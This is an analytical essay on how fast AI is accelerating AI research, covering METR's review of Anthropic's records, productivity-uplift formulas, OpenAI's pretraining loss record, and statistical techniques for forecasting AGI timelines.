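Part of the disagreement may be about what people mean by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict meaning: Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical employees who work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. An employee who finishes a program in a quarter of the usual time might still answer "4" in a survey.

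### Working backwards from code

Kwa tried to avoid opinions by starting from something Anthropic can count. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa set at one half. If AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with anything else, overall output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

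This formula makes a particular assumption about how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa tried other assumptions. The answer hardly changed, ranging from 2.75 when replacement was hard to 2.91 when it was easy. If replacement is hard, researchers would move their time away from coding, so AI would need to have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If it is easy, they would spend 83% of their time coding, and making coding 4.8 times as fast would be enough.

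The share of time researchers used to spend coding matters much more. The basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, so the estimate still depends on a guess.

Some of the extra code may also not be useful. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. A version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered with before, or code because they enjoy it. After all these considerations, Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though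 others at METR disagreed.

### From faster people to faster progress

Researchers who work twice as fast don't make progress twice as fast, because their experiments still have to run on the same chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt to account for this:

speed of research = labour uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both quantities are multiples of their earlier level. The table keeps compute at 1 to show only what AI adds. It treats every estimate as an uplift in all research labour, which overstates AI's effect in the first and last rows.

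| Estimate | Labour uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second experiment, upper figure | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's April survey | 4 | 2.1 |

Under this formula, AI has to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive before research goes twice as fast. That may be why Anthropic could publish a survey in April that put the productivity multiplier at 4 and also state that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. The two claims are compatible if the company believed its staff had exaggerated a little. Anthropic didn't publish its method, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

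Cotra adds that a model's capability depends on effective compute, which grows through both more training compute and better methods. AI that helps researchers speeds up only the improvement in methods. If each source contributed half of past growth, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If methods contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

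Cotra allowed for a two- to threefold speedup in methods. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the labour uplift is the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9. She raised this to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring used to compensate for that, but Anthropic can't hire fast enough to match the new pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress steady.

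An outsider who learns that AI has doubled a company's overall progress should infer that its researchers are several times as productive as before, and perhaps ten times. Each step of this inference compounds the uncertainty. If AI had sped up methods only 1.5-fold, Cotra's rule of squaring that speedup would give a 2.25-fold labour uplift.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined these records and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The records covered models that Anthropic had never released. METR did not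 ask to try those models and was not given the chance.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the new trend off METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies the old trend was about 15 points a year.

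That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers error in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

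Using other evidence as well as the index, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

One staff researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Employees who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated an average 12-fold gain in their own work from the best internal model. METR considered the polls very loose evidence. The average is close to the 10 that Cotra calculated, but both figures are so uncertain that the match could easily be a coincidence.

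METR was free to share its broadest conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is believable, since a competitor could learn a lot from records of what made training work better. But outsiders can see only the weaker evidence. The published index is consistent with a speedup as small as 1.1, and readers have to trust METR that the unpublished evidence supports something near 2.

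Other documents give that figure some support. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version contained a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements aren't independent of each other, because they all rely on Anthropic's records.

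### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Suppose progress really is going 1.9 times as fast. Some of the extra 0.9 may come from new staff, better training data or a training method that happened to work. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project took the AI share of the extra speed and added it to the old speed:

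speed due to AI = 1 + share from AI × (measured speed − 1)

With METR's figures, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or about 1.7. The next table repeats the calculation with other shares and speeds. It includes the result for all developers (1.4) and the values of 1.3 and 3 that wouldn't have surprised METR.

| Measured speed | 50% from AI | 80% from AI | 100% from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
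| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

A forecaster can therefore use 1.15 on a cautious reading of METR's report, or 2.6 on a bold one, without contradicting it. The share and the measured speed matter about equally near the middle of the table. Outsiders can't check the share because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a reason to doubt it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but they did by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have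 got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, in which case little of the extra 0.9 would be due to AI doing research.

Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with several changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation while models worked on an answer. Epoch can't separate their effects, but all are changes in how people built and ran models, which fits nostalgebraist's account. However, that account explains the late-2025 break better than the continued fast progress in October 2026. METR made the same distinction when it gave other causes a larger role at the start. A late adopter's catch-up should fade, so catching up will be a poor explanation if Anthropic's pace holds through 2027.

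dprkay raised a smaller doubt about the shape of the data. METR had argued that Anthropic's progress was more than a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived in April. dprkay agreed, but found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted the chart well. At an 80% share, that rate gives an AI contribution of 1.5 instead of 1.7.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. That reading no longer works once the chart includes the company's unreleased models. METR's access to those models is a real advantage, since an outside forecaster would have had to wait for the company to release something.

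### What the forecasters did with 1.7

The figure surprised Lifland and colleagues when they compared it with forecasts they had made from their own model less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. They estimated that the new figure was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

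Greenblatt was also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which agrees fairly well with Greenblatt's estimate of labour uplift, since the formula above turns 1.7 into 1.3. Mowshowitz was less sympathetic to the surprise, because Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier and people at the companies had been warning that progress was speeding up.

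The paper then estimates when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. It uses the simple extrapolations described earlier, Davidson's toy model, and a filtered version of its full model that keeps only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of automated research tasks | late 2027 |
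| Extend the growing uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software can improve itself without more chips | during 2027 |
| Full model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Full model, also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |

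The staff reports, the record of automated tasks and the straight line for research taste all leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates may be too late. But staff may overstate their uplift, which would make the date from their reports too early. The methods are also less independent than the table suggests, because most of them depend on Anthropic's measurements or its employees' beliefs.

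The filtered model gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up progress more and because most of the surviving simulations already have AI with good research taste. In the median surviving simulation, AI had matched a median human researcher by September 2026. Requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the forecast later because most of the surviving simulations had climbed to 1.7 more steeply than a rise from 1.2 in May.

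Every author expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

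It is less clear whether the surprise means the model is wrong. The model gave an estimate that high less than a 4% chance, so either the model is wrong, the estimate is too high, or something unlikely happened. The authors looked for mistakes in both their inputs and their equations, but they called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The February date still depends on the same equations, because filtering only removes simulations that don't match the new figure. If the equations were wrong about how AI's help would grow up to November, they may also be wrong about what happens next.

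METR's estimate deserves the same scrutiny. With a measured speed of 1.4 and a 50% share, AI's contribution is only 1.2, and the August model might have had nothing to explain. There were good reasons to take METR's central figure seriously, since METR had seen evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic had. But for now the August forecast relies heavily on a guess that METR itself called substantially uncertain.

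### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Before developers train a model to answer questions or write programs, they train it to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic had cited the same drawback to explain its redactions.

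Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Constant growth in compute wouldn't produce such a break. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the yearly improvement should shrink. OpenAI must therefore have increased its training compute unusually fast, found much better methods, or both.

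AI did not necessarily find the methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training process, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it previously couldn't. gw didn't claim to be certain of this, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

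The numbers make this quite plausible. Two years of progress at the old rate come to 0.044, while six months at the new rate come to about 0.08. Stored-up research could therefore supply more than half of the recent progress, and the share could be larger if the old rate was low because pretraining had stalled. But a backlog can be used only once. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, OpenAI will need another source of improvement, and AI's own research would be an obvious candidate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as next year, partly from AI.

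Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Lorica compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o, which had a capability score of 127, and o3, which had a score of 149. The gap is largely because OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own loss curve and also noted that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

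The capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and that measures of next-word prediction don't capture this skill. METR offered it in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

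The loss record is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about who or what improved it. It can't replace METR's estimate of AI's share, and it doesn't independently confirm the 1.7 figure.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil has long argued that full automation will come much later than these dates, and he doubts that AI research will set off a sudden intelligence explosion.

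Full automation is a more demanding milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher, so part of the gap between Erdil and the AI Futures Project comes from the definition. The benchmark trend alone can't explain the rest. Ten years of progress at Anthropic's current pace would equal about 19 years at its old pace. Someone who expects full automation to take more than ten years must think that the remaining work needs even more progress, that the pace will fall, or that rising scores on well-specified tasks don't carry over to the rest of what people do.

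The evidence from Anthropic is consistent with all three. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where a company can grade the result and train on it. Cotra's argument about easy ideas implies that sustaining a faster pace takes more and more help from AI. Experiments also still need chips. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a bottleneck that appears in 2028 could delay full automation by a decade.

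## How to reason about a step nobody has measured

Forecasters have to put numbers on things they can't observe, such as the compute needed for AGI or a bottleneck that may appear in 2028. Engineers and risk analysts face the same problem, and forecasters use several of their techniques. These can show how much a guess affects the forecast, and sometimes that it conflicts with the forecaster's other beliefs, but they can't substitute for a measurement.

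### Carrying a range through the formula

Suppose a forecaster guesses that AGI is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away, with a standard deviation of 2. From data, the forecaster estimates that developers gain 1.0 order of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives a wait of 6 years. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the wait is roughly:

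√((gap error ÷ growth)² + (gap × growth error ÷ growth²)²)

The guessed gap contributes 2 years of error and the growth rate contributes 1.2. Together they give √(4 + 1.44), or 2.3 years.

| Inputs | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.3 years |
| Half the error in growth | 2.1 years |
| No error in growth | 2.0 years |
| Half the error in the gap | 1.6 years |

Measuring growth better hardly helps here, because most of the uncertainty comes from the guessed gap. The growth rate matters more as the gap gets larger, since an error in the rate affects every year of the wait. With these errors, growth becomes the larger source of uncertainty once the gap exceeds ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a gap of about that size, which is partly why one badly researched growth rate distorted it so much.

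The formula is an approximation, and it misses that the errors are lopsided. If growth is 0.8 instead of 1.0, the wait lengthens by 1.5 years, but if growth is 1.2, it shortens by only 1 year. Monte Carlo simulation handles this correctly, but it doesn't make the forecaster any less uncertain. A million runs give the average wait to within about a day, but the individual results are still spread over several years.

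A simulation also needs more than a range for each input. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the gap is between four and eight orders of magnitude and that growth is between 0.8 and 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The wait could then be anywhere from 3.3 to 10 years. If the software treats every value in each range as equally likely and draws the two inputs independently, only about 2% of runs give a wait longer than 9 years. The 2% comes from those two assumptions, which nothing the forecaster knew justifies.

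Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, called such results overconfident. He had posed a similar problem to a mailing list of risk analysts. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave only the lowest and highest possible answers, while almost a third wanted to use probabilities. Ferson accepted that probabilities might be reasonable for a single unknown number, as opposed to something that varies, such as people's exposure to a chemical. AGI will arrive only once, so the objection is weaker for timelines. A forecaster can still publish the full range of 3.3 to 10 years beside the simulated one, so that readers can see how much the simulation's assumptions narrowed it.

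Assuming that inputs are independent can be a bigger mistake. In another of Ferson's examples, an analyst knows the exact distribution of each of two quantities and wants the chance that their product exceeds 14. If the quantities are independent, the chance is 6.5%. If the analyst doesn't know how they are related, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%. Trying every possible correlation doesn't reveal the whole range, because quantities can be related in ways that correlation doesn't capture.

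Guesses about AI are probably related to one another. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Someone with that outlook might choose both a small gap and fast growth. In the six-year example, a correlation of −0.5 between gap and growth raises the standard deviation of the wait from 2.3 years to 2.8, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 1.7. According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, one strength of Monte Carlo simulation is that analysts have to think about such relationships. The guidance also warns that they may have no reasonable basis for choosing a distribution.

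### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster changes an input and records how far the date moves. Making the gap 10% larger lengthens the six-year wait by 0.6 years, and making growth 10% slower lengthens it by about 0.7, so the formula is almost equally sensitive to both. The gap matters more in the example only because the forecaster is less sure of it. Moving each input across its own plausible range is therefore more useful than changing every input by the same percentage. Moving the gap one standard deviation either way gives a wait of 4 to 8 years, and doing the same with growth gives 5 to 7.5.

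Changing one input at a time can hide the worst cases. A large gap or slow growth alone gives a wait of at most 8 years, but the two together give a wait of 10.

It also matters whether errors are correlated. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, the confidence intervals for AI time horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors in many tasks partly cancel out, but a systematic error doesn't, so it could change the horizons more than twofold. Varying the human time for one task at a time would barely change the horizons, which could wrongly suggest that these times hardly matter.

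ErnestScribbler also changed the method to account for people who failed at a task as well as those who succeeded, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. At November's pace of improvement, that would bring a forecast forward by one to two months.

Changing a model's structure can matter far more than changing its inputs. When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model, part of the resulting delay in its forecast came from making experiments depend on compute as well as labour. Nobody could have discovered this by adjusting the old model's inputs. Similarly, the basic formula gives a date for every plausible gap and growth rate, because it assumes constant growth and so rules out a slowdown that would keep the gap from ever closing.

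A forecaster therefore has to repeat the analysis with different equations, and people rarely think of the ones that would undermine their own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders do some of this work by challenging a model's main assumptions and comparing its predictions with what happens. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

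### Multiplying steps

A forecaster can split a hard question into steps instead of guessing the answer directly. If AGI by a certain date requires several things to happen, the forecaster multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Small changes in the estimates have a large effect on the result. Ten steps at 60% each give an overall chance of 0.6%, while ten at 80% give 11% and ten at 90% give 35%.

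A 2023 essay used this method to put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%, defining it as AI that could do nearly any human task, including physical work, at a low cost. The steps covered software, hardware, and social and political events, with estimates from 16% to 95%. They included a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms, a 40% chance that AI could learn quickly enough, and a 16% chance that running it would cost about $25 an hour or less. These three estimates multiply to 3.8%. According to the essay, a final answer above 10% would require estimates that seemed unreasonably high.

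Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance of success, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. But the chance that all ten succeed is 30%, because there is a 50% chance that AGI is easy, and in that case all ten succeed 60% of the time. Success at the first step is evidence that AGI is easy, so it should raise the estimate for the second from 60% to 80%.

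People find it hard to adjust that much for a success they have only imagined. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference website, illustrates this with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver thought Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at most a 50% chance at each, and so gave him about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. According to the entry, a low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was to think that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance at the fifth.

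A list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he didn't need the sixth. In a forum discussion, one critic of the 2043 essay thought its step about fast learning was also unnecessary. People can learn to do research in about 20 years, so an AI that learned the same way ten times as fast would need only two. It could then help automate physical work.

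The same critic pointed out that unusual success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, better algorithms reduce the need for cheap chips. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 3% of the time. But if their distributions are symmetrical, their sum has a 50% chance of being above average.

The essay's authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities and that some of their estimates would otherwise have been much lower. They expected learning from the real world to be slow. Self-driving cars, for example, had taken longer to learn to drive than human teenagers, despite huge investment. They also argued that an AGI can't speed up the construction of the chips needed to train it, although less advanced AI could.

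Multiplying the estimates is correct if every step is necessary and every estimate is properly conditional, so Yudkowsky's advice to avoid this style of reasoning altogether, which Arbital quotes, goes too far. The method also helps people find where they disagree. For example, the critic of the 2043 essay could identify the 16% for running costs as the least plausible estimate. Raising the three estimates above to 80%, 80% and 50%, and leaving the rest alone, would increase the essay's answer from 0.4% to 3.3%.

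A forecaster who lists alternative routes to AGI instead of necessary steps can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of AGI. Ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, give a 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten depend on the same discovery, the chance may be little more than 10%.

The steps may also be so uncertain that a single final number is hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of three independent steps has either a 10% or a 90% chance of success, and that both values are equally likely. The average chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. Yet in seven of the eight possible combinations the chance is about 8% or less, and in the eighth it is 73%. Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay about the danger of an AI catastrophe, that "means are misleading" in cases like this. For a decision that can't wait, the average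 is still the right probability to use. But showing the eight combinations lets readers see how far the forecast could move once someone learns more about the steps.

### Giving weight to rival hypotheses

Forecasters who can't decide between two accounts of AI progress can assign each a probability and use those probabilities to weight the forecasts, as Cotra did with her biological anchors. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if current methods are enough, and 5% if researchers need a breakthrough. Equal weights give a combined chance of 32.5%, and moving ten percentage points of weight from one account to the other changes this by 5.5 points. Two people with different forecasts can then see whether they disagree about the need for a breakthrough or about the chance of AGI by 2030 in each case.

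When new evidence arrives, the forecaster should multiply each hypothesis's weight by how likely the evidence was under that hypothesis, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster might put 50% on current methods being enough, and think another year of steady progress has an 80% chance if they are and a 40% chance if they aren't. Seeing that progress would raise the 50% to 67%.

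This calculation compares only the hypotheses on the list. If none of them is relevant, it will still give the most weight to one of them, and averaging them won't help. For example, someone could make three estimates of a stranger's salary, one each from the stranger's shoe size, house number and birthday. The average of the three estimates might be steadier than any one of them, but it would be no more informative about the salary.

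It is sensible to keep some weight on "none of these", as Cotra did. But nobody can calculate what an unspecified hypothesis predicts, so the forecaster has to judge when the evidence favours it. A large weight on "none of these" is a reason to publish a wider range rather than move the median by some precise amount.

Combined forecasts can also have misleading medians. If one hypothesis puts AGI before 2030, another puts it after 2050, and each gets half the probability, the median could be any year in between, although neither hypothesis predicts AGI then. Planners would do better to consider each hypothesis separately.

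### When several methods agree

Agreement between methods is good evidence if they are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose each of *n* methods has the same standard error, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two. The error of their average is:

error of one method × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*)

If four methods each have an error of 3 years and their errors are unrelated, their average has an error of 1.5 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 2.8 years, hardly better than one method alone. Adding more methods with the same error and correlation cannot reduce it below about 2.7 years.

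Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is probably high. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches, and think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because all three show it. They also explain that models such as Cotra's and Davidson's have shaped expectations across research, industry and government. People who answer the surveys and trade in the markets belong to those groups, so some of the agreement may come from people reading the same models.

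Methods with the same author raise a similar problem. Three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026, and Kokotajlo added a fourth, based on how fast the world was moving compared with *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This check uses new evidence, because it compares the scenario with what has happened since. But its date still depends on the scenario, so it isn't an independent estimate of how much progress remains.

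Disagreement between methods is often more useful than agreement, especially when it comes from new data. Naam found a gap between benchmark horizons and those for real research work. Methods that start from the same benchmarks could have kept agreeing without revealing it. Because the two kinds of horizon measure different work, the forecaster has to decide which one matters for the milestone instead of averaging them.

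### Dropping simulations that miss the evidence

A long-range model usually makes predictions about the near future too. When one of these can be checked, the forecaster can discard the simulated paths that don't match the outcome and estimate the AGI date from the rest. Lifland and colleagues filtered their model this way after METR's report on Anthropic. Filtering updates the forecast on new evidence without anyone having to adjust each input by hand.

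Very few paths may survive. Here fewer than 4% did, even in the most aggressive version of the model. The new forecast therefore depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely and had probably thought about less carefully than their central estimates.

Discarding every path that misses a figure also treats the figure as exact, and the 1.7-fold speedup that the forecasters took from METR's report was far from exact. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of paths have a fast speedup and 96% have a slow one. METR has a 60% chance of reporting a figure like 1.7 if the speedup is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. After such a report, the chance that the speedup is fast should rise from 4% to 20%, but discarding the paths that miss the figure would raise it to 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by keeping all the paths and weighting each by how well it fits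 the evidence, though they have to guess how reliable the evidence is.

Neither method can find the right answer if no path has the right structure, so a surprising result should also make the forecaster less confident in the model. In the invented example, the model gives a 12% chance of a report like METR's. Suppose the forecaster had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was wrong, and a 50% chance of such a report if it was. The chance that the model is wrong should now rise to 51%.

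More evidence doesn't always narrow a forecast. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about the Automated Coder. One of the model's developers expected it to do so on average, but thought the range could easily widen if progress turned out to be slow. In the basic formula, slower progress turns the same error in the gap into a larger error in years. An error of two orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by 2 years if AI developers gain one order of magnitude a year, but by 4 years if they gain only half of one.

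### Asking experts

Where there are no data, forecasters can ask experts. Structured elicitation is meant to get more out of them than a single survey would. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed for forecasting, organisers collect answers from a group of experts, summarise them, and send the summary back for another round, so that the experts can consider arguments they had missed.

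Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used this method to find out which questions forecasters should work on. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered the first questionnaire. After the experts discussed a summary of the answers, 12 of them scored each proposed question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The experts gave high priority to validating forecasts before their outcomes are fully known. The study produced a research agenda and did not estimate when AGI will arrive. The 17 invited experts who didn't take part might have answered differently.

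Experts who revise their answers over several rounds can end up agreeing more without becoming more accurate. The group learns something when they revise because of a good argument, but when they revise because most of the others disagree with them, their errors only become more alike.

Organisers can judge which experts to trust by testing their calibration on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture about 18 of the true values. An expert who captures only 14 is almost certainly giving ranges that are too narrow, and the organisers can give that expert less weight or widen the ranges.

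Research on geopolitical forecasting gave Gruetzemacher and colleagues some hope that people could also forecast the parts of AI progress that are hard to quantify. But geopolitical forecasters can answer many questions with near deadlines and learn from their scores, which AGI forecasters can't yet do. Test questions can identify people who are generally overconfident, but an expert who is well calibrated about next year's chip sales might still have no idea how much compute AGI needs, which nobody has measured.

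Experts' answers also depend on how organisers frame the question. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, which is longer than the total time to AGI in many current forecasts. Between two recent surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. New AI systems may justify some of that change, but answers that move so far are a weak basis for a precise input. Organisers can at least ask the question in two ways and publish both results.

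### How to read a timeline model

A reader can check most of this without rebuilding the model:

1. Write down the exact milestone, including how cheap the AI has to be and whether it must do physical work.
2. Mark each input as measured, inferred or guessed. For the guesses, find out who chose the range and whether they had already seen what date it would give.
3. Convert each range into years. In the basic formula, divide the error in the gap by the orders of magnitude gained per year.
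4. Change related guesses together, first as an optimist would and then as a pessimist would, and note the earliest and latest dates.
5. Start the model a few years in the past and compare its results with what happened, as titotal did.
6. Find a forecast with different equations and, if possible, different data. If the dates differ, look for the assumption responsible before averaging them.
7. Pick something that people will be able to measure within a year. Write down what the model predicts for it, and what result would be a reason to stop using the model.

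## How well have forecasts built on guesses done?

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score a forecast of its date. People can already score forecasts of the inputs, such as the cost of training runs, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a given year.

### Inputs: the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered forecasting questions about possible catastrophes. Eighty of them were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. Three questions were close enough to inputs of Cotra's biological anchors model to compare, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted their median answers into Cotra's units. The last column below uses Epoch AI's recent growth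 rates for training costs and chips, and Crox's rate for algorithmic progress.

| Quantity | Superforecasters | Cotra | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| Price of compute halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed for the same result halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 8 months |

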